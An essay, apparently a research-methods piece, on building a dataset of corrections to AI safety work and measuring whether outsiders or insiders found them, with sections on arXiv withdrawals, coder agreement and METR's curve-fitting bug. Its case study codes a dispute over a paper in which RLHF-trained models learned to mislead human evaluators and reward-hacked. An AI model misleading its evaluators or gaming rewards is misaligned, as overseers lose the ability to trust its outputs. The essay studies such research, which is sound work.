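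With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The last two rows show that access to the story greatly affected accuracy. They don't show that the missing text caused the reward hacking, because the hacking had already disappeared while the story was still cut short. Either the newer language model or the new instructions must explain that, but the critics did not test these separately. Their summary goes beyond their results when it attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the two problems with access to the story. Their argument that an effect is fragile if it vanishes after such changes is better supported.

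They also did not repeat the study with human subjects, which provided the paper's headline numbers, or retrain with the task-specific reward model, although its input also left out the story. For the programming problems, they found that the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens. They suggested that this might encourage dense programs that people find hard to check, but did not run a training experiment to test this. Each run on QuALITY needed eight high-end processors for about three days, and their budget was tight. They describe their evidence as partial and accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

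The critics sent the original authors their initial results in late 2024 and more in June 2025. They posted a version on LessWrong, dated 1 December 2025, and invited the authors to respond alongside it. A later version appeared on ICLR's blog track. The authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a realistic, flawed judge, as earlier research had done, because people with little time can't check every answer against a long article. They defended cutting texts short as common in popular training software and said that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They stood by the word "unintended" because they had never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception directly, but they conceded that intention is a matter of degree and that people could reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

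The reply has some force, because real evaluators work with incomplete information and a reward model with the same weakness is a fair thing to study. But the judges in one of the earlier studies the authors cited had help, including a tool that verified quotations from the story, and the reward model here had none. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper never mentions withholding or shortening the story. A reader told only that the pipeline was standard would be unlikely to guess that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The defence is also weaker for the language model than for the reward model, since a judge's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the system answering the question.

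The authors don't appear to have published a further response. One reader of the forum post used an AI model, Fable 5, to search the same code. Its output listed the shortened texts and a few possible bugs in the training algorithm. The reader had not checked those bugs, so they don't count as corrections under the test above until somebody does.

### Coding the dispute

The claim in question is that the misleading behaviour emerged under a standard pipeline. Measured against it, the critique breaks down as follows.

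| Finding | Kind | Strict | Broad | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories cut too short for the language model to answer | Flawed design | No | Yes | Disputed | 3 |
| Reward model never saw the story | Flawed design | No | Yes | Disputed | 3 |
| Programming tasks and answers cut short | Critique, since nobody tested the effect on the results | No | No | – | – |
| Accuracy rose to 72% after the fixes | Evidence for the first two findings | Not counted separately | Not counted separately | – | – |
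| Released model chose B in 88.5% of cases | Contradicts no published claim | No | No | – | – |

The critique therefore contributes two corrections under the broad definition and none under the strict one. A study that counts only accepted corrections would record none under either definition.

Neither problem meets the strict definition, although the critics call both major bugs, because the code reproduced the reported pattern and didn't contradict the paper's description, which left these details out. The authors say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, and they defend the shortening as ordinary practice. If they had said they hadn't noticed the 482-token limit, the same code would have counted as a coding bug and met the strict definition. Authors can therefore influence both the kind of error and its status by how they describe their intentions afterwards. Coders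 should give more weight to what the authors wrote before anyone complained, if there is a record of it.

The rule counts these as two findings because the fixes are in different parts of the code, and making one would leave the other problem in place. This count is also debatable, since a coder could merge them on the grounds that neither model received enough of the story. Both findings get the same severity because the critics did not measure their effects separately.

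That severity is 3 because the critics reversed the accuracy result in one set-up out of three and did not repeat the human study. The general conclusion is now less certain, but nobody has shown it to be false. A coder who thinks "standard" was the whole point of the paper could defend a 4.

The critique has errors of its own. Besides overreaching about the cause of the reward hacking, it gives the proportion of shortened programming tasks as about 35% in one place and roughly 30% in another. A coder who notices such errors should not add them to the dataset, which is meant to contain errors that other people found and documented. The coders' own discoveries would come disproportionately from the papers they happened to read most closely.

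### How much the choice matters

An author's acceptance is good evidence for a correction, because authors have strong reasons to resist admitting errors. But a study that counts only accepted corrections lets authors decide which outside findings it includes. As Brewin observes, a system that relies on authors to correct themselves depends on their objectivity, which is not always reliable.

PubPeer gives some idea of how many findings would be missed if only formal journal notices counted as corrections. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós classified 17,244 articles by the content of readers' comments on the site. In 14,290 of them, the comments alleged an honest error, a methodological flaw, manipulation or publishing fraud such as plagiarism. Journals had issued an erratum, expression of concern or retraction for 21.5% of these. The share was 18.6% across all 17,244 articles, including those that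 had attracted only praise or scholarly disagreement.

People often mistakenly pair the higher percentage with the larger total. Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, write that only 21.5% of more than 17,000 reported publications were corrected, and Maddi and colleagues make the same mistake.

| Type of comment on PubPeer | Articles | With an editorial notice |
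|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | 10,989 | 20.5% |
| Critical review | 2,539 | 4.3% |
| Publishing fraud | 1,698 | 29.4% |
| Methodological flaws | 1,195 | 19.2% |
| Honest errors | 408 | 21.1% |
| Lack of information | 284 | 8.1% |
| Positive review | 131 | 1.5% |

Manipulation makes up about three-quarters of the 14,290 articles, and most of them are in biology and medicine. Honest errors and methodological flaws are closer to what an AI safety study would collect. Together, those two rows have 315 notices for 1,603 articles, or just under 20%, so the figure is low even without the misconduct cases.

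A stricter rule that counted only retractions would exclude far more papers. Maddi and colleagues found that about 5% of 93,563 publications discussed on PubPeer had been retracted, although many discussions of the other papers did not allege an error serious enough for a retraction.

The four in five complaints that led to no notice weren't necessarily all valid. PubPeer doesn't verify what its users allege, and Ortega and Delgado-Quirós acknowledge that some of the accusations may be unfounded. Their keyword-based classification agreed with manual coding 88.1% of the time. Some investigations were also still under way, and the researchers extended the trend from earlier years to estimate that 34.1% of the criticised articles published in 2019 would eventually receive a notice. A journal's notice also doesn't show that the author agreed with the criticism, so 21.5% is only a rough guide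 to how often AI safety researchers would accept an outside correction.

The first section's invented dataset, which had 18 corrections by outsiders and 12 by insiders, shows how this affects the outsider share. Suppose the authors accepted all 12 insider corrections, and accepted 8 of the outsiders' corrections, disputed 6 and left 4 unanswered. Suppose also that 10 corrections from each group were bugs or mathematical errors, and that the authors accepted 6 of the 10 from outsiders.

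| What the investigator counts (all numbers invented) | By outsiders | Total | Outsider share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted corrections, strict definition | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| Accepted corrections, broad definition | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| All corrections, strict definition | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| All corrections, broad definition | 18 | 30 | 60% |
| All critiques | 81 | 90 | 90% |

Some of the 10 disputed or unanswered corrections may be mistaken. If none are, outsiders found 60% of the valid corrections. If 3 are, outsiders found 15 of 27, or 56%. If all 10 are, outsiders found 8 of 20, or 40%, the same share as when only accepted corrections are counted. So as long as the accepted corrections are valid, the share of valid corrections that outsiders found is between 40% and 60% under the broad definition. A study can give readers this range by publishing both figures, without settling every dispute.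 Counting all critiques gives 90%, well outside the range.

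## Collecting corrections into a dataset

Listing the corrections that people in the field remember is the easiest way to start a dataset, but it can overstate the share found by outsiders. People mostly remember corrections that caused an argument, and an author who fixes her own table seldom causes one. In a hypothetical field with 40 corrections, outsiders found 18, or 45%. Ten of the 40 set off long public disputes, and outsiders found 9 of those. An investigator who collected only those ten would report an outsider share of 90%.

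The investigator needs a sampling frame, a list of published works fixed before anyone looks for errors in them. The investigator then searches every work on the list, or a random sample of them, in the same places and for about the same amount of time. Works with no corrections stay in the dataset, marked as searched. The investigator leaves out corrections to works outside the frame, even interesting ones they already know about. Posting the list publicly before the search starts lets readers check that nobody added a paper later because its correction had become well known.

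The list should also end well before the search begins, because people have had little time to find mistakes in recently published work. Two years is a reasonable gap. The search should cover the same length of time after publication for every work.

### Choosing the list of works

Nobody keeps a complete list of AI safety research, but several partial ones exist. The smallest is in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, September 2024), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It lists 61 technical safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, few enough for one team to search all of them thoroughly. The researchers found them by reading through the companies' websites and searching arXiv for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the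 three.

That list leaves out universities, non-profits and independent researchers, as well as anything the companies published other than papers. It also misses company papers with none of the search terms in their titles, unless a company's website links to them. The faulty best-of-n formula dates from 2020 and the disputed paper on misleading answers from September 2024, so both fall outside the list's dates. An outsider share based on this list would describe three wealthy companies, where authors have many colleagues who could catch a mistake first.

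*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* offers a much larger sampling frame. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Papers from a non-profit such as METR are included only if someone at one of those eleven institutions was a co-author. For most of the papers, the title or abstract also had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer", which excludes much of the mathematical work on how an idealised agent would behave. The frame also includes research on bias and privacy that many people would not call AI safety.

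Anyone who reuses this frame to look for corrections has to restore some of what the researchers removed. They filtered out errata and retractions, so the investigator must search for those separately. When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, they generally kept the published one, but only the preprint has a version history on arXiv. They also excluded system cards, in which companies report how they tested a new model, although these contain many safety claims that could be wrong.

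*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a forum post, describes a third list, built from citations. The search began with about 350 papers that an AI model had found, then gathered roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them. The model read about 3,000 that it classified with confidence as AI safety papers, and the database now holds close to 4,000. This method can include authors from any institution, but according to the post it favours work related to the starting papers and under-represents blog posts and other work that isn't on arXiv.

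A sampling frame that adds forum posts needs a separate rule for selecting them, such as including every post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum in a given year that reports an experiment or a proof. The Alignment Research Dataset already gathers such posts. In the discussion under its forum post, a developer working on the dataset said that it did not yet collect comments, where readers would probably report most errors.

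| Frame | Works | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 61 | Everyone outside three companies; results not published as papers |
| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 1,178 | Most non-profits and independents; much theory; system cards |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | Nearly 4,000 | Forum posts; papers that cite little of the starting set |
| Forum posts chosen by a rule | Depends on the rule | Formal papers; posts on other sites |

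It is probably best to combine these lists, remove duplicates, and draw separate random samples of company papers, university papers, other papers and forum posts. The investigator should publish an outsider share for each group as well as an overall one, because the overall figure depends on the mix of works sampled. If outsiders found 80% of corrections to forum posts and 40% of corrections to papers, an investigator could get almost any overall figure between the two by changing how many posts to include. Some investigators may also want to sample prominent works more heavily, but this causes problems because those works have more readers looking for mistakes.

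### What arXiv versions and withdrawals record

For papers, arXiv is a good place to start because an author cannot change the text of an announced preprint without creating a new version. arXiv's guidance page *To replace an article* asks authors to describe their changes in a comments field, with examples such as "Corrected typos". The version history has one small gap, since an author who fixes a mistake before the afternoon deadline on the same day leaves no separate version.

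Many papers have no second version to compare. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports that authors never updated 60.5% of the computer science preprints that were later published elsewhere, and 73.0% of those that weren't. When a paper has more than one version, a coder can run a program that highlights the differences between them, then read every changed number, equation and conclusion.

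A changed number isn't necessarily a correction. The authors may have run the experiment on more data, or uploaded the version that a conference accepted. Unless they or someone else says that the old number was wrong, the change doesn't meet the definition of a correction. The coder should log it as a possible silent correction and ask the authors about it. Publishing the number of these unexplained changes would be useful, since many may fix mistakes that insiders found.

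Authors can also withdraw a paper from arXiv, but they must give a specific reason, which arXiv displays publicly along with who withdrew the paper (*Withdrawing an article*). Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) used these reasons to build a dataset called WithdrarXiv, which covers withdrawals up to September 2024. They used GPT-4 to sort the reasons into ten categories, including plagiarism and unfinished work. The largest category was critical errors, with 6,018 cases.

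Many of those comments are too vague to use, because an author may write only that the paper contains "some mistakes". In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) filtered the comments into a smaller dataset, WITHDRARXIV-CHECK, for testing whether AI models can find errors in papers.

| Step | Cases left |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal comments that Rao and colleagues collected | 16,395 |
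| GPT-4 classifies the reason as a critical error | 6,018 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash judges that the comment clearly specifies the error | 2,190 |
| Zhang and Abernethy remove further cases by hand | 1,225 |

They manually removed cases that the model had wrongly let through, repeated versions of the same paper, and comments not in English. They also removed comments with suspiciously identical wording, such as one about a crucial sign error in equation 1. That comment seems to have been a template that arXiv once provided, so an author who copied it may have withdrawn the paper for some other reason.

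An AI safety study should copy most of this procedure, with two changes. First, it should include errors that a reader could not detect from the manuscript alone, such as bugs in code. Zhang and Abernethy had good reason to exclude these for their purpose, but in a field that depends on experiments, doing so would remove some of the most important corrections. Second, a person should read a random sample of the 3,828 comments that the model rejected, to estimate how many were wrongly rejected. Zhang and Abernethy manually checked only the comments that the model accepted.

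Rao and colleagues also replaced names in the comments with placeholders to protect privacy. The software even removed names from theorems, which Zhang and Abernethy had to restore. A comment thanking a reader for spotting the mistake would no longer identify the reader, which is a serious loss for a study of who finds errors. The investigator should use the dataset only to locate withdrawn papers and then read the original comments on arXiv.

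Withdrawals alone won't provide many cases. Rao and colleagues put the withdrawal rate in arXiv's machine-learning category at 1.3%, and about 40% of all arXiv withdrawals were for critical errors. At those rates, a frame of 1,178 papers would contain about six withdrawals for error. If safety authors describe their errors as vaguely as other authors do, only about two of the six would come with a clear explanation of what was wrong.

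The investigator should save a copy of every file as soon as the frame is fixed. According to arXiv's guidance, the source files of earlier versions remain available after a withdrawal, and Zhang and Abernethy obtained them for 216 of the 245 papers in their test set. But in *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) could not download the source files for any of 25 randomly sampled papers withdrawn for duplicating earlier results. The full text should still be available as a PDF, but source files make it much easier to compare equations between versions.

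### Other places to search

Several machine-learning conferences use the website OpenReview for peer review. ICLR's public comments appear there, and ICML has begun to publish the reviews of accepted papers, along with the authors' responses. The site also keeps successive versions of papers. *CASIMIR* (2024), a dataset built from it, contains 36,733 pairs of consecutive versions from 15,646 articles, with their reviews. A coder can therefore sometimes see a reviewer point out an error and the authors fix it in the next version. Such a fix counts as a correction to a published work only if the paper was already public, for example as a preprint.

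A comment on OpenReview may have no visible effect on the paper. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one that accused an ICLR 2025 submission of suppressing contrary evidence. The official in charge rejected the paper, but the conference overruled that decision and highlighted the paper. A coder who looked only for changed decisions would miss the dispute. Comments can also be deleted. In November 2025, someone posted the identities of reviewers under 600 papers, and the organisers deleted those comments and froze public commenting, according to ICLR's account. They had good reason to, but the freeze also prevented critics from reporting errors there that week.

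Errata and changelogs are the clearest sources when they exist. Teams often keep a changelog, a dated list of changes, for a dataset or benchmark, and some companies add similar notes to their blog posts. Such notes usually describe the error but often omit who noticed it. For web pages without notes, the investigator can compare the current page with older copies in a public web archive, although the archive may not have saved the page before it changed.

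Many teams publish their code on GitHub, where users can report faults as "issues" and each saved change to the code is a "commit". Both record small bugs that nobody would write a paper about. But most issues have nothing to do with a published result, and may instead concern installation or a feature added after the paper came out. The coder has to check that the faulty code produced a number or figure in the paper, which may mean working out which version of the code the team ran. GitHub also misses faults that people report by email and faults in unreleased code.

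This source deserves extra effort because existing collections of errors tend to leave code out. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) excluded errors that a reader would need outside code or data to detect, as Zhang and Abernethy did. Its collection, drawn from arXiv withdrawals and PubPeer comments, contains 91 errors in 83 papers. It includes only errors that the original authors had acknowledged, so an outsider share estimated from it would leave out disputed and unanswered cases.

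On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, the coder should read the comments under each post in the frame and search both sites for later posts that link to it. Comments are dated and usually easy to attribute to an account, though the account may not carry a real name. Authors can edit their posts after a reader objects, so the sentence the reader criticized may no longer be there.

Social media is harder to search. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, which researchers have cited nearly 14,000 times. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but finding this out means piecing together comments from several websites. An investigator can't do that for hundreds of papers, so it's reasonable to search only one or two platforms for each paper's title and link.

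Workshops, reproducibility tracks and conference blog tracks publish longer critiques. These are good sources because the critics explain their evidence. A critique almost always cites the paper it criticises, so the coder can look through the works that cite each paper in the frame instead of searching every workshop. Some of these critiques have few readers. By Schaeffer and colleagues' count, one in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it disputes, so a search sorted by citations could easily miss it. Published critiques also tend to address errors large enough to justify an article.

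Error bounties, in which authors or funders pay people who find mistakes, can produce excellent records of corrections, because somebody has to check each claim before paying and the payment identifies who made it. But they pay outsiders, like the browser bounties run by Google and Mozilla. If only a few papers in the frame have a bounty, those papers could raise the outsider share by themselves, so the dataset should mark which corrections came from a bounty.

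### What to record about each correction

Each error gets one row in the dataset. The table below lists the fields, with one of the two findings about the RLHF paper as an example.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Title, authors, where it appeared, and which version | The ICLR 2025 paper on models that learn to mislead people |
| Claim | The exact sentence, number, equation or code | The behaviour emerged under a "standard RLHF pipeline" |
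| Error | What is wrong, its kind, and whether it meets the strict definition | Code cut the stories to 482 tokens; flawed design; broad definition only |
| Dates | Publication, first private report, first public report, authors' reply, coding | First results sent to the authors in late 2024; public post on 1 December 2025 |
| Status | Accepted, disputed or unanswered | Disputed |
| Severity | Level 1 to 5 | 3 |
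| Finder | The person or group who first identified the error | Chandna, Fluri and Carroll |
| Evidence for the finder | The passage that identifies them, and how sure the coder is | The critics' own account of reading the code |
| Access | What the finder could use | Public code |
| Ties | Shared employer, past joint papers and private access, each in its own column | Still to check |
| Prominence | Citations, votes, comments and press coverage | Counts for 30 November 2025 |

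Each tie needs its own column because, if the coder enters only "outsider", recalculating the share under another definition would require investigating every case again. A separate field records the evidence for who found the error, so readers can see whether the name comes from a public acknowledgement or a guess.

The coder should record how prominent the work was just before the correction became public, because a dramatic correction can bring a paper many new citations and comments. When an older citation count is hard to recover, the coder should note the date of the count that was available.

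Coders also need different entries for "none" and "unknown", because a blank in the column for past joint papers could mean that the coder found none or that nobody looked. Each row should list every source in which the correction appeared, with a saved copy of each page.

### Checking that coders agree

Two people should code every candidate without seeing each other's answers. Son and colleagues had a second group audit the first group's work. This helps catch mistakes, but an auditor who has seen an answer may be inclined to accept it. An audit also can't show how often two people would reach the same answer independently.

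The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of candidates on which the coders gave the same answer. This can be misleading, because two people who answered at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 if the coders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two coders sort 100 candidates into corrections and mere critiques. Each labels 50 as corrections, and they agree on 42 corrections and 42 critiques, so their observed agreement is 84%. If each had picked 50 corrections at random, both would have said "correction" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and "critique" another 25%, making chance agreement 50%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.68.

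The same 84% agreement can come from much worse coding when one label is rare. Suppose each coder labels only 10 of the 100 candidates as corrections, and they agree on 2 corrections and 82 critiques. Chance agreement is 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa falls to 0.11. Between them, the coders labelled 18 candidates as corrections but agreed on only 2. This could easily happen in AI safety, since a search of forums and GitHub will turn up far more critiques than corrections.

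*To Err Is Human* provides a real example. Its AI checker and its human reviewers each judged which of 263 confirmed mistakes were potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The checker chose 76 and the reviewers chose 86, with 62 in common, so they agreed on 225 of the 263 mistakes, or 86%. Chance agreement would be 57%, which makes kappa about 0.66. This is slightly lower than in the first invented example, even though the raw agreement is higher. Severity is evidently hard to judge even when everyone accepts that the mistake is real.

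A study should calculate kappa separately for each field that requires judgement, using the answers coders gave before discussing them. Weighted kappa is better for severity because it counts a disagreement between levels 3 and 4 as smaller than one between levels 1 and 5. Hiding the finder's name from coders while they judge the error also helps keep the finder's reputation from influencing them.

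Before the main work begins, the coders should practise on 20 or 30 candidates from outside the sample and rewrite any rule that they interpret differently. They will still disagree about some cases. To see whether this matters, they can calculate the outsider share twice, once from each coder's original answers. If one set gives 55% and the other 58%, the disagreements matter little, but 40% and 65% would mean that the definition is still too loose.

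### Testing how much the search missed

Even perfect coding can't make up for corrections the search missed. *To Err Is Human* measured this kind of gap by planting 90 mistakes in copies of the researchers' own papers and running the AI checker on them. The checker caught 60%. An investigator can't plant false corrections on public websites, but can run a similar test with real ones.

Before the search starts, somebody who won't take part in it should compile a set of corrections to works in the frame. Published complaints about flawed papers, such as the examples Schaeffer and colleagues list, are a convenient source of outside findings. The best way to collect inside findings is to ask authors which mistakes they have found in their own papers and where they announced them. The searchers should not see this set until they finish.

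The overall recovery rate is useful, but the rates for outsiders and insiders matter more. Here is an invented result.

| Known corrections | In the test set | Recovered by the search | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by outsiders | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Found by insiders | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Total | 30 | 24 | 80% |

A search that recovers 80% of known corrections can still give the wrong outsider share if it finds outsiders' and insiders' corrections at different rates. Suppose the frame contains 50 documented corrections by outsiders and 50 by insiders, and the search finds 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. The investigator would then have 45 corrections by outsiders and 30 by insiders, and would report an outsider share of 60% instead of 50%. If the search had missed 20% of both groups, the share would have been correct.

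The 60% is a rough estimate because the test included only 10 insider corrections, so it's safer to use it to improve the search than to adjust the final share. For instance, the four missing cases might all be notes in GitHub commits, which would mean the coders had searched the issues but not the commit messages. After fixing that, the investigator needs a new set of known corrections for the next test, because the improved search will do well on the cases that prompted the improvement.

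The recovery rates will probably still be too high, because the test set contains only corrections its compiler already knew about, and those are usually easier to find than the rest. Asking authors about minor mistakes as well as embarrassing ones reduces this problem. A second person can also repeat the whole search for a random tenth of the works, including those where the first search found nothing. If that person keeps finding corrections to works marked as having none, the first search was too shallow, even if it recovered most of the test set.

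## Tracing each correction to the person who found it

After listing the corrections, the investigator has to work out who noticed each error first. The name on the fix often doesn't show this, because authors normally correct their own papers even when someone else found the mistake. What people wrote before the fix is usually better evidence. The investigator can look for it by working backward from a work that changed or forward from a published critique.

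A study needs to work both backward from works that changed and forward from public criticisms. Working backward leaves out errors that the authors dispute or ignore. Insiders who notice a mistake in their own paper can fix it without any public criticism, so working forward alone would probably overestimate the outsider share.

### Backward from a changed paper

The coder first dates the fix by finding the last version of the work that contains the error and the first version that doesn't. A public report that appeared after the corrected version can't have prompted the fix, although its writer may have emailed the authors earlier.

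Next, the coder reads what the authors wrote about the change, such as an erratum, a changelog or the comments field on arXiv. The coder can also compare the acknowledgements in the two versions. A name that appears only in the later one may belong to the person who reported the error. The name is only a lead, since authors also thank people for comments on other parts of a paper, but it gives the coder someone to ask.

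For errors in code, a GitHub repository can provide a more exact record. GitHub shows which commit last changed each line, so the coder can find the one that removed the fault. The commit message may include the number of an issue, which shows who reported the fault and when. The person who made the commit may have fixed a fault that someone else found. But if someone outside the project submitted the fix as a pull request (a proposed change that the code's owners can accept), that person probably found the fault too.

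Some teams work in a private repository and copy their code to the public one in large batches. The public history then shows the date of the copy, which could be weeks after the fix, and leaves out the discussion that led to the fix.

Finally, the coder searches GitHub issues, OpenReview comments, forum threads and social media posts for anyone who described the same error before the fix. The search should continue after the first match, because somebody else may have reported the error earlier.

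### Forward from a critique

Here the coder starts with a dated critique and lists each error it identifies. The coder saves a copy of the critique and of the work as it stood that day, since either may change. Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025), in *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, report that moderators occasionally removed their PubPeer comments for reasons they never learned. Some of the authors' replies also disappeared.

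The next step is to follow the critique through later papers, posts and code. For papers, OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly works run by a non-profit, and Semantic Scholar, a search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, are useful and free.

| Where to look | What the coder can see | What the coder will miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAlex | Which scholarly works cite the critique, including many preprints | Most forum posts, code and web pages; what the citing work said about the critique |
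| Semantic Scholar | Citing works, often with the sentence around the citation | Most forum posts, code and web pages |
| Forum backlinks | Later posts and comments on the same forum that link to the critique, with dates | Mentions without a link; discussion on other sites |
| Replies to the critique | The authors' response, if they posted it there | Responses elsewhere or in private |
| GitHub references | Issues and commits that link to a reported fault | Fixes whose authors linked to nothing |

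Semantic Scholar shows the sentences around each citation, which saves a lot of reading because they often make clear whether a later researcher accepted the critique or only listed it as related work. OpenAlex often merges a preprint and its published version into one record. This helps with counting citations, but the coder still has to open both versions to see which one mentions the critique.

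Tracing corrections through citations alone misses many cases. Authors who quietly fix an error have no reason to cite the person who found it, and bug reports on GitHub don't have reference lists. Even published critiques can be hard to trace this way. The critique in Distill drew 2% as many citations as its target, a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a classifier), so at least 98% of the papers that cite the original don't cite the critique. Some of those papers may discuss the same flaw, but a coder who only followed the critique's citations would miss them.

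Forum backlinks fill part of this gap. The forum post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* criticises a METR paper and was written by someone who had contributed to one of the paper's sets of tasks. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong, lists backlinks below the post, including comments from December 2025, January 2026 and March 2026, and another post from February 2026. A citation database would be unlikely to contain any of them.

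The coder also needs to check the criticised work itself, for the same length of time after every critique. Each error needs its own check, because authors may fix one and leave another. Aquarius and colleagues found that 9 of 55 corrected articles still had unresolved problems, or had others that were found only after the correction.

### Grades of evidence

The evidence for a finder ranges from a direct statement to a suspicious coincidence, so the coder should grade it. Four grades are enough.

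| Grade | What the coder has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: Named | The authors state who found the error, whether it was someone else or themselves | An erratum thanks a reader for reporting a bug |
| B: Matched | Somebody publicly identified the error on a known date, and the authors later fixed that same error | A GitHub issue points to a faulty line, and a later commit changes it |
| C: Timing only | Somebody criticised the work shortly before the fix but did not identify the error | A reader writes that the results look too good, and a bug fix follows a week later |
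| D: Unknown | No evidence points to anyone | A changelog entry reads "fixed several bugs" |

For grade B, the report and the fix must concern the same error. If a reader reports that a script counts refusals as correct answers, and the authors then change how they calculate averages, the correction gets grade C because it doesn't fix the error the reader reported.

If the authors dispute or ignore a correction, there is no fix to match, so the coder credits the earliest dated report that identifies the error and gives it grade B. This rule applies to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's two findings about the RLHF paper. The original authors already knew that the reward model was not given the story, but knowing that is different from discovering that it undermines a claim.

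Even a grade A attribution can be wrong. Authors may thank the person who wrote to them without knowing that this person's colleague found the error. They may also say they found an error themselves when someone else prompted them, as can happen with retraction notices. The coder should accept such statements unless an earlier public report contradicts them, and should record any contradiction.

The main outsider share should be calculated from corrections with grades A and B. Grade C evidence is too weak to include, but the investigator can add those cases in a second calculation to see whether they change the result. Coders should grade each correction before looking up where the suspected finder works, so that their expectations about outsiders don't influence how they read the evidence.

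These grades favor outsiders. An outsider can reach grade B by posting a complaint that the authors later act on. An insider who mentions a bug at a team meeting leaves no public trace, so the case is grade D unless the authors later write about it. Dropping the unknown cases would therefore tend to raise the outsider share, and the calculation has to allow for that.

### A study that tracked its own reports

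Aquarius and colleagues had an unusual advantage in attributing corrections, because they had reported most of the errors themselves. They had planned to review animal studies of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. They became suspicious because hundreds of compounds appeared to work in animals but none had worked in patients, so they checked all 608 articles for duplicated or manipulated images, both by eye and with a program called Imagetwin.

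They flagged 250 articles and dropped 7 of them after contacting editors or authors, or after a closer look. They had identified the problems in 231 of the remaining 243 problematic articles. Starting in August 2023, they posted the problems on PubPeer under the lead researcher's own name and also told the journals or publishers. At the end of July 2025, they checked what had happened to every article.

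| Editorial action | Due to their findings | Not due to their findings |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | 46 | 9 |
| Expression of concern | 7 | 0 |
| Notice that the publisher was investigating | 5 | 0 |
| Retraction | 16 | 3 |

Their reports therefore led to 84% of the corrections. They had a dated record of each complaint to compare with the notice, which is much easier than reconstructing the history years later. They also put the list of problematic articles and PubPeer links online, so others can check the attributions.

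However, they did not publish their rule for deciding that a correction was "due to our findings". Some notices may have credited them, while others may simply have appeared after they complained. Journals often didn't tell them about editorial decisions, so they presumably had to infer some of the links. An AI safety study that copied their method should assign each case one of the grades above and publish it.

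The person who prompts a correction may not be the one who first found the error. For example, an author might notice a duplicated image, do nothing for a year, and correct it when a critic complains. If that happened in some of the 46 cases, Aquarius and colleagues' count of the corrections they prompted would still be right, but the share of errors first found by outsiders would be lower than 84%. The share could also be higher, because other outsiders may have prompted some of the 9 corrections that Aquarius and colleagues did not.

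The 84% reflects how much work one group put into a single subject. If they had never looked, most of the 46 corrections would probably not exist. An AI safety dataset could have the same problem if one critic had systematically checked a large part of the sampling frame, so it helps to report how many corrections each finder contributed.

### Silent corrections

In one of the 46 cases, a corrected image replaced the faulty one without any notice. Aquarius and colleagues complained to the publisher, which added a correction notice months later. They were well placed to notice the replacement because they knew which image had been wrong. A reader who first saw the article after the replacement would have had no reason to suspect anything.

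One case in 46 is weak evidence of how common silent corrections are in AI safety. Journals have formal procedures for correcting an article, which this publisher eventually followed, but a company blog may have none.

To document a silent correction, the coder needs a copy of the work from before the change. If there isn't one, the coder can use a public complaint that quotes the original sentence. The coder then checks whether the authors explained the change somewhere other than the paper's own page, such as on GitHub or social media.

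An earlier complaint can also settle whether an unexplained change counts as a correction. If a reader had already shown that the old number was wrong, and the new number matches the reader's calculation, the change counts and the reader is the finder at grade B.

Silent corrections are easier to confirm when an outsider found the error, because there is a complaint to compare with the change. When nobody outside the team noticed the error, there is no such complaint, and the correction may never enter the dataset.

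In many notices, the authors admit a mistake but leave out its size, its cause or who found it.

### METR's time-horizon correction

METR corrected one of the best-known measurements in AI safety on 3 March 2026. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

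To estimate it, METR has each model attempt about 230 tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The method was supposed to choose the h and β that made the observed results most likely, by maximising the log-likelihood:

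L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

S is the fraction of attempts at a task that succeeded, and w is a weight that stops a large group of similar tasks from dominating the estimate. But as METR later explained, the code had been maximising something else:

C × L − β², with C = 10

Subtracting β² penalises steep curves. Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization and often use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Here, it made all the curves slightly too flat.

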